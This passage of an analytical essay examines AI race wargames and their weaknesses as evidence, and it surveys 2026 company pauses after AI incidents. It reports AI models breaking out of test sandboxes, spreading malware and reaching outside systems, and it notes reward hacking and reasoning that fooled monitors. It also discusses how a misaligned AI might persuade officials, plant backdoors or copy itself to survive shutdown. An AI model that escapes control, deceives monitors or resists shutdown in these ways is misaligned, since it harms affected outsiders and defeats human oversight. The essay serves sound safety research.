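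| Teams deploying | Independent systems, and all must be safe | Copies of one design | Independent systems, and one safe system is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 70% | 97% |
| 4 | 24% | 70% | 99% |

The designers' choice is reasonable, since an unsafe system might do irreversible harm before a safe one could respond. But players can't test that choice by playing. The facilitator applies the same rule whatever they do, so they would come away with the same lesson even if the rule were wrong.

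### How much depends on the referee

A facilitator's judgement is harder to check than written rules. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much outcomes can change when only the method of adjudication changes. The experiment used 378 actions from nine scripted games about an incident in which AI agents broke into a company's servers. Epstein kept the original 20-sided die roll for each action and changed how the number needed for success was set. In one version, a rulebook set it. In the others, an AI judge adjusted the rulebook's number, an AI judge chose its own number, or a panel of four AI judges decided.

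In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook required a 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, required a 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had two of the judges rule on the same actions again. They changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when they started from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they judged freely. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions, so the overall success rate didn't reflect most of the disagreement between methods. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed in every repeat run.

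These judges were AIs, so the experiment doesn't show that human facilitators are equally inconsistent. If four teams each take two policy actions per turn, they take 40 over five turns. A human facilitator with the same 15% rate of inconsistency would change about six of those rulings on a second judgment. One of the six could be the break-in that gives China the final technology, so a single inconsistent ruling could change how a game ends. Patterns across dozens of games are more reliable because random changes tend to cancel out, though any bias that all the facilitators share would remain.

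### Who played and who kept the record

The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks.

Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered observations. If *N* games come in clusters of *m*, and the correlation between games in the same cluster is *r*, they carry about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent games. If each facilitator's games count as a cluster of about 14, the 43 games are equivalent to about six independent games when *r* is 0.5 and about 19 when *r* is 0.1. Nobody has measured *r*, and the correction doesn't account for the rules, which all the games shared.

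Most of the games have no completed form, so the study relies heavily on facilitators' memory. They probably remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one with a less dramatic ending.

The players came from a fairly narrow group. A fund linked to the effective altruism movement paid for some of the early work, and the movement's conferences hosted five of the games. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. Of the other seven, six were elsewhere in Europe and one was in Singapore. Groups found the game by word of mouth, and players tended to be young, well educated and affluent.

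At least 39 of the games included players with a background in AI, who brought expectations as well as knowledge. Someone who has read for years that AI companies will race already has an idea of how the role should be played. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that better-informed players tended to focus the game more on race dynamics and coordination problems. Players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets.

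*AGIxAnimals wargame* describes a more obvious case. The organisers ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged, then wrote a new scenario to test whether the strategies of animal advocates would survive rapid AI progress. They chose participants for their potential influence on the animal movement and gave them roles such as governments, AI companies and meat producers. Animal welfare was naturally a major topic. This is weak evidence that it will be a major topic when superintelligence arrives, and the same caution should apply when people who worry about AI races play a game about one.

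### What the designers can say in reply

Gruetzemacher and colleagues state most of these limits themselves, so some of the overconfidence comes from readers, though the sample's flaws remain. The debrief after a game also lets players challenge the facilitator's rulings, which Avin and colleagues consider crucial for exposing the facilitator's biases.

A stronger reply is that a rule can produce a result and still be realistic. If a real AI race would give nearly everything to whoever finishes first, a game should reward finishing first, and the sabotage that follows is informative. The games then support the claim that people who expect the winner to take nearly everything often cheat and attack, but they can't show whether a real race has those stakes.

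Players also did some things the rules didn't require. Nobody told the two Chinese teams to sit together and plan as one. Players also pursued more advanced AI before the designers had formalised the victory conditions, so those conditions can't explain why they did. In almost all the games of the first tabletop version, Avin and colleagues saw players put all the research resources they could spare into ever more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. However, there were only a few of these games, and including a technology tree encourages players to advance along it.

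Specialists have defended wargames in general as research. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, regards gaming as inherently a research method. *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that games capture human decisions that computer models leave out, and that players, unlike survey respondents, must deal with the consequences of their choices. It suggests using games alongside other methods so that each can offset some of the others' weaknesses.

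Comparison with other teams' existing exercises can't settle the argument. RAND's "Day After" format has no victory conditions, and the Robot Insurgency groups wanted China's help instead of trying to beat it. That could be because the format doesn't reward winning, or because a rogue AI was already attacking everyone. The experiment in which pairs of strangers played rival companies had no facilitator, but whoever was ahead at the end still won.

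Groups can also agree because they were given the same scenario. The same six issues dominated all three European sessions that Shamir and colleagues describe, including how to deal with a national AI champion and how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model. The designers had put a state-backed developer and an open-weight model into the scenario, so officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France were very likely to discuss them.

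### A test that could separate rules from incentives

To find out which patterns depend on the rules, researchers would have to change the rules and see what happens. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a similar approach at RAND, where the design of a superpower crisis game let researchers record the play, change important variables and run the game again. Others have varied the players. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) is one of a set of games that researchers ran around the world over two years to compare behaviour across countries and cultures. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran a three-year series of games, told the Hoover Institution in an interview that publishing the series meant releasing the full design and data so that others could replicate the work.

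An experiment on AI races could combine these approaches. Half the games would keep the present victory conditions, and in the other half all the teams would win together if nobody deployed an unsafe system. Within each half, some games would allow secret actions and others would make every action public. Some groups would consist of people who work on AI risk, and others of officials and managers who don't. The researchers would assign rules to groups at random. They would also run some games with Chinese players in the Chinese roles.

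The adjudicators should not help design the game or have a stake in the result. Epstein collects remedies from wargaming handbooks, such as panels, rotating the adjudicators and recording the reasons for each ruling. Downes-Martin would go further and analyse the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players'. Epstein also suggests showing before any run that the alternative path is reachable. If no sequence of moves can produce a lasting treaty, for example, the rules alone explain why none occurs.

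Before the first game, the researchers would publish a list of the events they planned to count, such as attacks on the leading team and broken treaties. People who didn't know which rules each group had played under would then count these events in the transcripts. If attacks remained just as common when everyone could win together, the victory conditions probably weren't causing them. If attacks almost disappeared, the finding would hold only for races where winning matters as much as it does in the game.

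The experiment would require many games. Suppose runners-up attack in 60% of games under the present rules, and allowing a shared victory would cut this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 42 games under each set of rules. That makes 84 games, or about 336 hours of play at four hours each. The same games could also test secrecy and the players' backgrounds, but would probably detect only effects about as large. War on the Rocks points out that running a game several times averages out some of the players' quirks but never all of them.

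The policy-tree games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out of their study may already allow an easier test. If governments kept up with the companies in those games, their slowness in the other 43 was probably due largely to players having to invent AI policy in half an hour.

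## How players respond to warnings that an AI is misaligned

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, no team delayed deploying its final system because of imminent safety concerns. Facilitators explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost every game, and players knew that a safety roll would follow deployment.

No team with a finished system ever decided to wait because the system might be dangerous. In some games, teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached either of the final technologies. Almost every game had a team that championed safety, but companies praised it in talks with governments while postponing safety research.

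### What zero delays can show

If the games are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a delay, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 games is (1 − *p*)^43. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of delay is about 7%.

But the games shared facilitators and core rules, so they weren't independent. If they provide as much evidence as about 19 independent games, the upper bound rises to 15%, and if they provide only as much as six, it rises to 39%. The count should also exclude any game that ended before a team could deploy, for instance because global stability reached zero, and excluding such games would raise the bound further.

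Faulty memory probably affects this result less than most of the study's other findings. A team that stepped back at the last moment would have been a striking exception, so at least one of the three facilitators would probably remember it.

Even the widest of these bounds applies only to more games of the same kind. Deployment is the climax of a session that has lasted several hours, and players want to see how the story ends. If the roll goes badly, they lose only a game. A chief executive who deploys a dangerous system risks real lives but, unlike a player, also has investors and employees who may want a release. Real companies could therefore be more or less cautious than players, and no statistical correction can determine which.

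Other exercises, and events at AI companies in 2026, give a better idea of how a warning about a particular system can fail. People may not see the warning, may not believe it, may believe it but think that falling behind a rival would be worse, or may act on it too late.

### Warnings that nobody sees

In the Optimal China game, the American companies' safety tests missed a power-seeking AI. The tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI's ethical limits would have prevented. The player who described the game knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is hard to construct situations that would reveal either.

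Passing a test like this should not reassure anyone. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that their AI seeks power, and that 95% of harmless AIs would pass the test. If only 40% of power-seeking AIs would pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 15%. If 95% of them would pass too, the chance stays at 30%, so a company could pass hundreds of such tests and learn almost nothing about whether its AI seeks power.

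Someone at the table decided what the tests in the game covered and what they found, so the game can't show that real tests would have failed. But real tests have missed comparable problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access.

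In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test designers asked the models to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

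Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has since added tests for these behaviours, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

### Warnings that people explain away

People can also see the evidence and accept an innocent explanation. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed this.

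Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

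Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. OpenAI's new monitoring system also draws on models' reasoning. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives or goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

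False alarms make it easier to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use too long. If 95 of every 100 warnings are false, a reviewer who dismisses every warning is right 95% of the time but misses every real problem.

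In a game with an AI player, the AI can argue its own case. The player who wrote about Optimal China noticed that people under an AI's influence could rewrite its specification to match the AI's own values. This could make an AI dangerous even if it was obedient and willing to accept correction at first. Warnings could then fail even if nobody ignored them, because the people responsible for judging them would already agree with the AI.

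Governments also have to judge systems they have never examined. In Two Moonshots, RAND's scenario about a race with China, participants had to decide whether China could build AGI in 12 months and whether an American company had already done so. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. A company can demonstrate what its system can do, but it can't demonstrate the system's goals in the same way, because a misaligned AI might behave perfectly throughout the demonstration.

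### Warnings that rivalry outweighs

A player can fully believe a warning and still have a reason to deploy. Suppose a rival is about to deploy its own system, which will be safe with probability *q*. The player's system will be safe with probability *p*, and if any deployed system is unsafe, the outcome is worth 0 to everyone. The player values finishing alongside the rival at 100, and living in a world where only the rival finished at *v*. Deploying is worth 100 × *p* × *q* on average, while waiting is worth *v* × *q*. Both values are multiplied by *q*, so waiting is better only if *v* is greater than 100 × *p*.

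A player who puts *v* at 80 should therefore wait if the chance that the system is safe is below 80%. A player who dreads the rival's victory and puts *v* at 20 should deploy unless the chance of safety is below 20%, so a warning should change that player's decision only if it raises the chance of disaster above 80%.

The companies in Intelligence Rising often dealt with this conflict by promising safety and putting off the work. The rules make postponement tempting, because early research on capabilities can add to a team's AI talent. A company that starts with four units of talent and gains one each turn has seven by the fourth turn, so a safety project looks easier to staff later. But by then the company may need all seven to keep up with a rival, and theft or a published breakthrough can make the game end sooner. A promise takes up no talent and may please a government that is offering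 resources. The government can't easily check the promise, because companies can keep their research secret.

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, reported by Predd and colleagues in October 2025, participants advising a US president faced the same conflict. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety favoured an understanding with China. Ideas for removing bottlenecks to American progress included investing capital, relaxing energy regulations, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

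Participants also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage, that is, a better estimate of *v*. They disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. This makes it hard to respond to a warning, because an adviser who thinks China is a year from permanent dominance and one who thinks the lead would be temporary can read the same safety memo and recommend opposite policies.

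However, the exercise is only indirect evidence of how players respond to alignment warnings, because neither turn of the scenario included a report of a misbehaving system. The participants' concern about safety probably reflected views they already held. Someone who already favoured racing might also have played down the risks to justify it, so the link between beliefs and recommendations doesn't show which caused the other.

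Players seem more willing to cooperate when the danger is unmistakable. In Robot Insurgency, where rogue AI agents had already attacked the whole world, Smith and colleagues found that all four groups wanted China's help. RAND concludes from a simplified model of the race between countries that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have a way to coordinate. RAND thinks coordination must rest on common knowledge of the global risks, which means Washington and Beijing must each see the danger and know that the other sees it.

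### Warnings that people act on too late

The AI researcher David Krueger played in an AI 2027 exercise in Washington with prominent AI thinkers and people from government. The AI conspicuously went rogue, giving the players what Krueger calls "the biggest warning shot we could hope for". They believed the warning and overcame their rivalries well enough to unplug the servers worldwide. But locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

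The players assessed the situation at the end instead of acting out the takeover, and largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power. Their defeat therefore depended on this judgement and on the assumption that such an advanced system could survive on a few machines. If it had needed a whole data centre, a shutdown that took months might still have worked.

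If the assumption is right, a late shutdown has to be almost perfect. Suppose the AI has copied itself to 10,000 computers and inspectors clean 99.9% of them. Ten copies are still running, and one might be enough to make the shutdown fail. The inspectors would have had a much easier job in the first week, when there were perhaps 20 copies.

Krueger thinks the players also hurt their chances by switching off every other AI that might have competed with the rogue one. But leaving those systems running would have meant trusting them, possibly with a great deal of power, just after seeing an AI turn against them. Krueger wonders whether defeating a rogue superintelligence this way would require racing to hand power to other AIs. The players had no time to find out which of those systems deserved trust, and a real government might not have time either.

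The real incidents also involved long delays. The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones. A later search covered about 481 million and found nothing else as severe. The AI was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was trying to complete an exercise and wasn't trying to stay hidden, so the seven-month delay mattered much less than it would have in Krueger's game.

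Companies have since tried to react faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run, so a response within an hour could have cut them short. But a fast response doesn't help if the monitor accepts the model's explanation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though neither this system nor faster alerts would bring back a copy that had already escaped.

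### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on new models in 2026 after seeing signs of misbehaviour. Their own accounts, along with press reports, describe these main cases:

| When | Company | What it stopped or reversed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly |
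| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| By July 20 | OpenAI | Paused staff access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure that tests had missed |
| By August 18 | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | A break-in at another company, and a new model's hacking ability |
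| By August 31 | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had reached the live internet |

The break-in that led to OpenAI's August pause was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company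 had also started to revise its main safety document.

In September, an OpenAI model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such training. By late October, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without internet access, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

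OpenAI and Anthropic both put resources into safety while competing with each other, whereas the companies in Intelligence Rising tended to put off doing so. OpenAI says its security work caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of an effort it began before the summer's incidents.

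But these decisions differ from delaying a finished system with a rival close behind, partly because the pauses were short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, whereas a single turn of Intelligence Rising represents two years. A company with a one-month lead can stop for 11 days and still be ahead, but a player who pauses has to give up a whole turn. The same players might have accepted a two-week pause if the game had offered one.

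The companies were also responding to incidents that had already happened, some of which affected outsiders, and they knew some of the repairs needed. OpenAI, for example, could check whether it had closed the gap in its filters. A company that suspects its AI of hiding its goals has no comparable way to tell when the problem is over, so a pause could go on indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI also had similar problems that same summer, so each probably had less to lose by slowing down.

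The models' behaviour was also milder than in a typical AI 2027 exercise. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to conceal their actions or coordinated with other AIs. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer released models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how worrying this is and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where additional safeguards apply. A company can accept a known flaw on these grounds when the likely damage is limited, but a team in Intelligence Rising can't, because one unsafe system ruins the world.

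OpenAI made a decision closer to the choice in the game when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In August, the run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, and it had strong rivals. But the model was unfinished, and nobody expected its release to decide the world's future. OpenAI also chose to publicise the delay. A company that saw a similar warning and carried on would have less reason to tell anyone, so published cases probably make companies look more cautious than they are.

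Anthropic and OpenAI both say that restraint by one company isn't enough. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which it thinks requires verifiable coordination between industry and government. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants all developers to prove their safeguards before passing agreed limits. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to do to pass it. Both companies have an interest in rules that also slow their rivals, but their argument matches what the facilitators saw in Intelligence Rising, where teams sometimes paused together early on but never stopped alone at the end.

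## Whether people or language models can play a misaligned superintelligence

The players in Krueger's game didn't act out how the hidden AI would outmanoeuvre everyone else, and perhaps nobody could have. Adler pointed out that a person playing a superintelligence can only use plans that a person can think of. The facilitator then has to judge whether those plans would work for something far more capable than anyone in the room.

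### The limits of a human AI player

A weak chess player can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to name its moves. A person or language model playing a superintelligence has the same problem. The player can announce a result instead of a plan, for example that the AI finds a flaw in a data centre's security, and let the facilitator decide whether it succeeds. This leaves room for superhuman ability, but the outcome then depends on the facilitator's beliefs about AI. If the facilitator requires a detailed plan, the AI is limited to strategies its player can think of.

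Schelling remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, which is a good reason to involve several people in the exercise. But even a group will miss some of what a superintelligence would try, and the players won't know what they missed.

Players in the AI 2027 team's wargames may have missed strategies that even a human could devise. In the scenario's slowdown ending, a company committee locks the shared memory used by copies of its misaligned AI, Agent-4. A reader asked why Agent-4, which ran the company's cybersecurity, would allow this when it could have hidden a way back into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to restrict it. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received so far, and replied that none of these things had happened in the wargames, perhaps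 because the players lacked imagination. The author wasn't sure that hiding a way back in or allowing the theft would be safe for Agent-4, and also suggested that it might be excellent at research but too weak at corporate politics to get its way.

More games would help uncover plans like these. If an AI player has a 10% chance of thinking of a plan in any one game, the plan has a 96% chance of coming up at least once in 30 games. If the chance per game is 1%, that falls to 26%. A plan that no human can think of never comes up, however many games people play. Giving the role to a group, as *The Treacherous Turn* does, adds human ideas but has the same limit.

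A human player can also make the AI too capable. The player has ordinary social skills and clear goals from early in the game, and a real AI might have neither. The same player could underrate the AI's hacking ability and overrate its understanding of boardroom politics.

A win by the person playing the AI is more informative than a loss. If that person can take over using only moves that a skilled human could make, a more capable system could probably do it too, whereas a better planner might have succeeded where the person failed. But a win is only informative if the facilitator's rulings were realistic. If the AI wins because the facilitator granted it a superhuman ability, the result mostly reflects that ruling.

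### Dice, a person or a script

Exercises represent the AI in three main ways, and each leaves out something different.

| How the exercise represents the AI | Example | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety roll | Intelligence Rising | How much risk teams accept when they are competing | How an AI might hide its goals, or how people might notice |
| A person with assigned goals | AI 2027 exercises | How an AI could use rivalries between people, and whose help it would need | Plans that no person would think of |
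| A script for an AI that doesn't communicate | Robot Insurgency | What a government would want to do but can't | Whether its response would have stopped the AI |

With dice, nobody has to portray a superintelligence, so bad acting isn't a problem. But dice also make misalignment a known kind of risk, like bad weather. A team can improve its odds, but the AI never responds to what the team does.

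If the AI is silent and scripted, nobody has to invent its motives, and participants can't guess its intentions from a colleague's face. But it can't lie, bargain or make threats, so participants get no practice at dealing with an AI that does. To let the AI negotiate without participants seeing the player's face, a facilitator could keep the player in another room and pass messages in writing. The player would still be human, but tone of voice and old friendships would matter less.

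### How easily the AI persuades people

AIs in the AI 2027 exercises can take control early by persuading the people they advise and exploiting any conflict among those people. The player who compared Plan A with Optimal China doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

Persuasion is unusual because the AI player can actually do it at the table, whereas hacking happens only in the facilitator's narration. Players have more reason than a real president to be suspicious from the start, because they know the exercise is about AI risk. But someone playing the president has only half an hour to decide, no civil service to consult and nothing at stake outside the game, so they may be easier to persuade. It's hard to tell which of these differences matters more. When the AI tries to persuade people whom nobody plays, such as voters or generals, the facilitator has to decide whether it succeeds,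 as with any other action.

These rulings can easily decide the game. Suppose a takeover requires five officials to follow the AI's advice, and each decides independently. If each has a 95% chance of following it, the takeover succeeds 77% of the time. At 80%, it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 50% only 3%. Real officials wouldn't decide independently. An AI that had won over one could use that person to pressure the others, but an official who caught it lying could warn them.

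The player concluded that, whether or not the takeover is likely, it may be worth training AIs to avoid undue influence over their users, because an AI could follow its specification and still be very persuasive.

### How many AIs to model

The critic who wanted Optimal China to contain thousands or millions of AIs reasoned that most of an AI's goals will come from its instructions and the software around it, while the company's specification will mainly set limits. On this view, two copies of the same model with different instructions would be two different AIs of equal intelligence.

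Because a few groups held most of the computing power, Kokotajlo thought one to four AI factions were a reasonable approximation. In one phase of the game, the most advanced model wasn't public, and a single AI was far ahead of the rest. In another, the public had access to the most advanced AIs, which might have mattered more if governments had managed to agree on a pause.

The approximation is better at some stages of the game than at others. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of each group's share. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal groups that would be just as concentrated. Suppose the largest group in Optimal China grew from 20% to 50%, the top five always held 90%, the other four were equal, and the rest were too small to count. The world would then have the equivalent of about six equal factions at the start and between three and four at the peak.

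Concentration only partly answers the objection, because it measures power, not coordination. A single person playing every AI knows all of their plans. The player can make the AIs fight, as happened in Optimal China, but never has to find out whether another AI would join a plot or report it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on the monitored AIs failing to coordinate. An exercise could test whether AIs would coordinate by giving two of them to different people and letting them communicate only through messages that the company's safety team might read.

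### Language models in the players' seats

Language models can play hundreds of games, but most experiments with them as players simulate military crises, not AI races. The models play national leaders or their advisers, so the results are mainly evidence about whether models can stand in for people, and less about whether they can play an AI, which might seem a natural role for them.

In the most direct comparison, which is now old, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024) gave 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, a fictional crisis between the US and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team and its discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues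 call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) did find an effect of character. They simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Doves were instructed to avoid war at all costs, and hawks to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were. This finding may be compatible with the previous one, because these instructions are objectives, and a model can follow an objective without being good at imitating a personality.

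By 2026, language models were much more sophisticated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The software occasionally replaced the action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

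The models reasoned about what their opponents believed, and they signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Nobody told them to deceive, although they had to choose a signal and an action separately, which encourages deception. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. An organiser who tested a model in one kind of game could badly misjudge how it would play in another. Payne thinks such simulations are a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

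People and models can also play in the same exercise. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The five-turn crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. An AI race exercise could similarly have people play the human roles and a model play the AI.

### Where the escalation comes from

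Payne's results set off a debate about why models escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had already found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that all five models they tested escalated to some degree and tended to get into arms races.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' difficulty de-escalating to the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would behave.

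League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives. They put two AI players in charge of nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own agendas. The countries avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the designers told the side with the extra weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

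Luck probably doesn't explain the contrast with Payne's games. If every run had a 95% chance of nuclear use, the chance of even two runs both avoiding it would be 1 in 400. But League and Dawson point out that their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned goals at first and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered.

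Objectives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds, varying only the language, and asked for a decision in the tenth. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). The objective was the same in both languages, so the difference must have come from something the models had learned. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes what models decide.

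Sceptics make the same argument about Intelligence Rising, an AI race exercise where the rules reward winning and the teams attack each other. League and Dawson ran the sort of test those sceptics want: they changed one side's objective and got a different ending. Their test used language models in a border dispute, so it can't settle the question for people in an AI race, but it shows that a single sentence in the briefing may be enough to start a war.

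### AI races with language models

A few projects bring language models into an AI race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put them in charge of two to five companies, each of which could develop AI slowly and safely or go faster at the risk of losing its final reward. Before interpreting the choices, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the state of play or calculating the value of a choice. Such a model might race ahead because of an arithmetic error, which an observer could mistake for recklessness.

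The seven models also behaved differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Human players were more diverse than the models, so a game with the same model in every seat could make a race look more predictable than it is. Both this experiment and Intelligence Rising represent the danger from AI as a probability rather than as a character that someone plays.

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* is closer to a full exercise. Five human teams play the US, China, two American AI companies, and a coalition of Europe and other allies, and a language model acts as game master. There are six rounds, each covering about six months. Each round allows six and a half minutes for the briefing, talks and decisions, so players have little time to examine a warning. The game's world is based on *AI 2027*, and in its timeline the most advanced AI turns out in late 2027 to have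 been scheming against its creators. No team plays that AI. The game master narrates what happens next, so the model that judges the teams' plans also decides what the misaligned AI does.

### Casting a language model as the misaligned AI

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play as people do in matrix games, in which players argue about whether an action would succeed, because models don't hold grudges against the facilitator or forget things in the way people do. Cohen also points to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and asks why anyone would trust such a player to follow the rules or keep a secret. These are good objections to having a model play a president, but they are weaker when it plays a misaligned AI, since behaviour that would be strange in a human is part of that role.

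A model that plays a schemer convincingly may not be one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of research on deception. In most of the studies it covers, researchers told models to deceive or strongly steered them towards it. It remains unresolved whether training gives models deceptive aims of their own.

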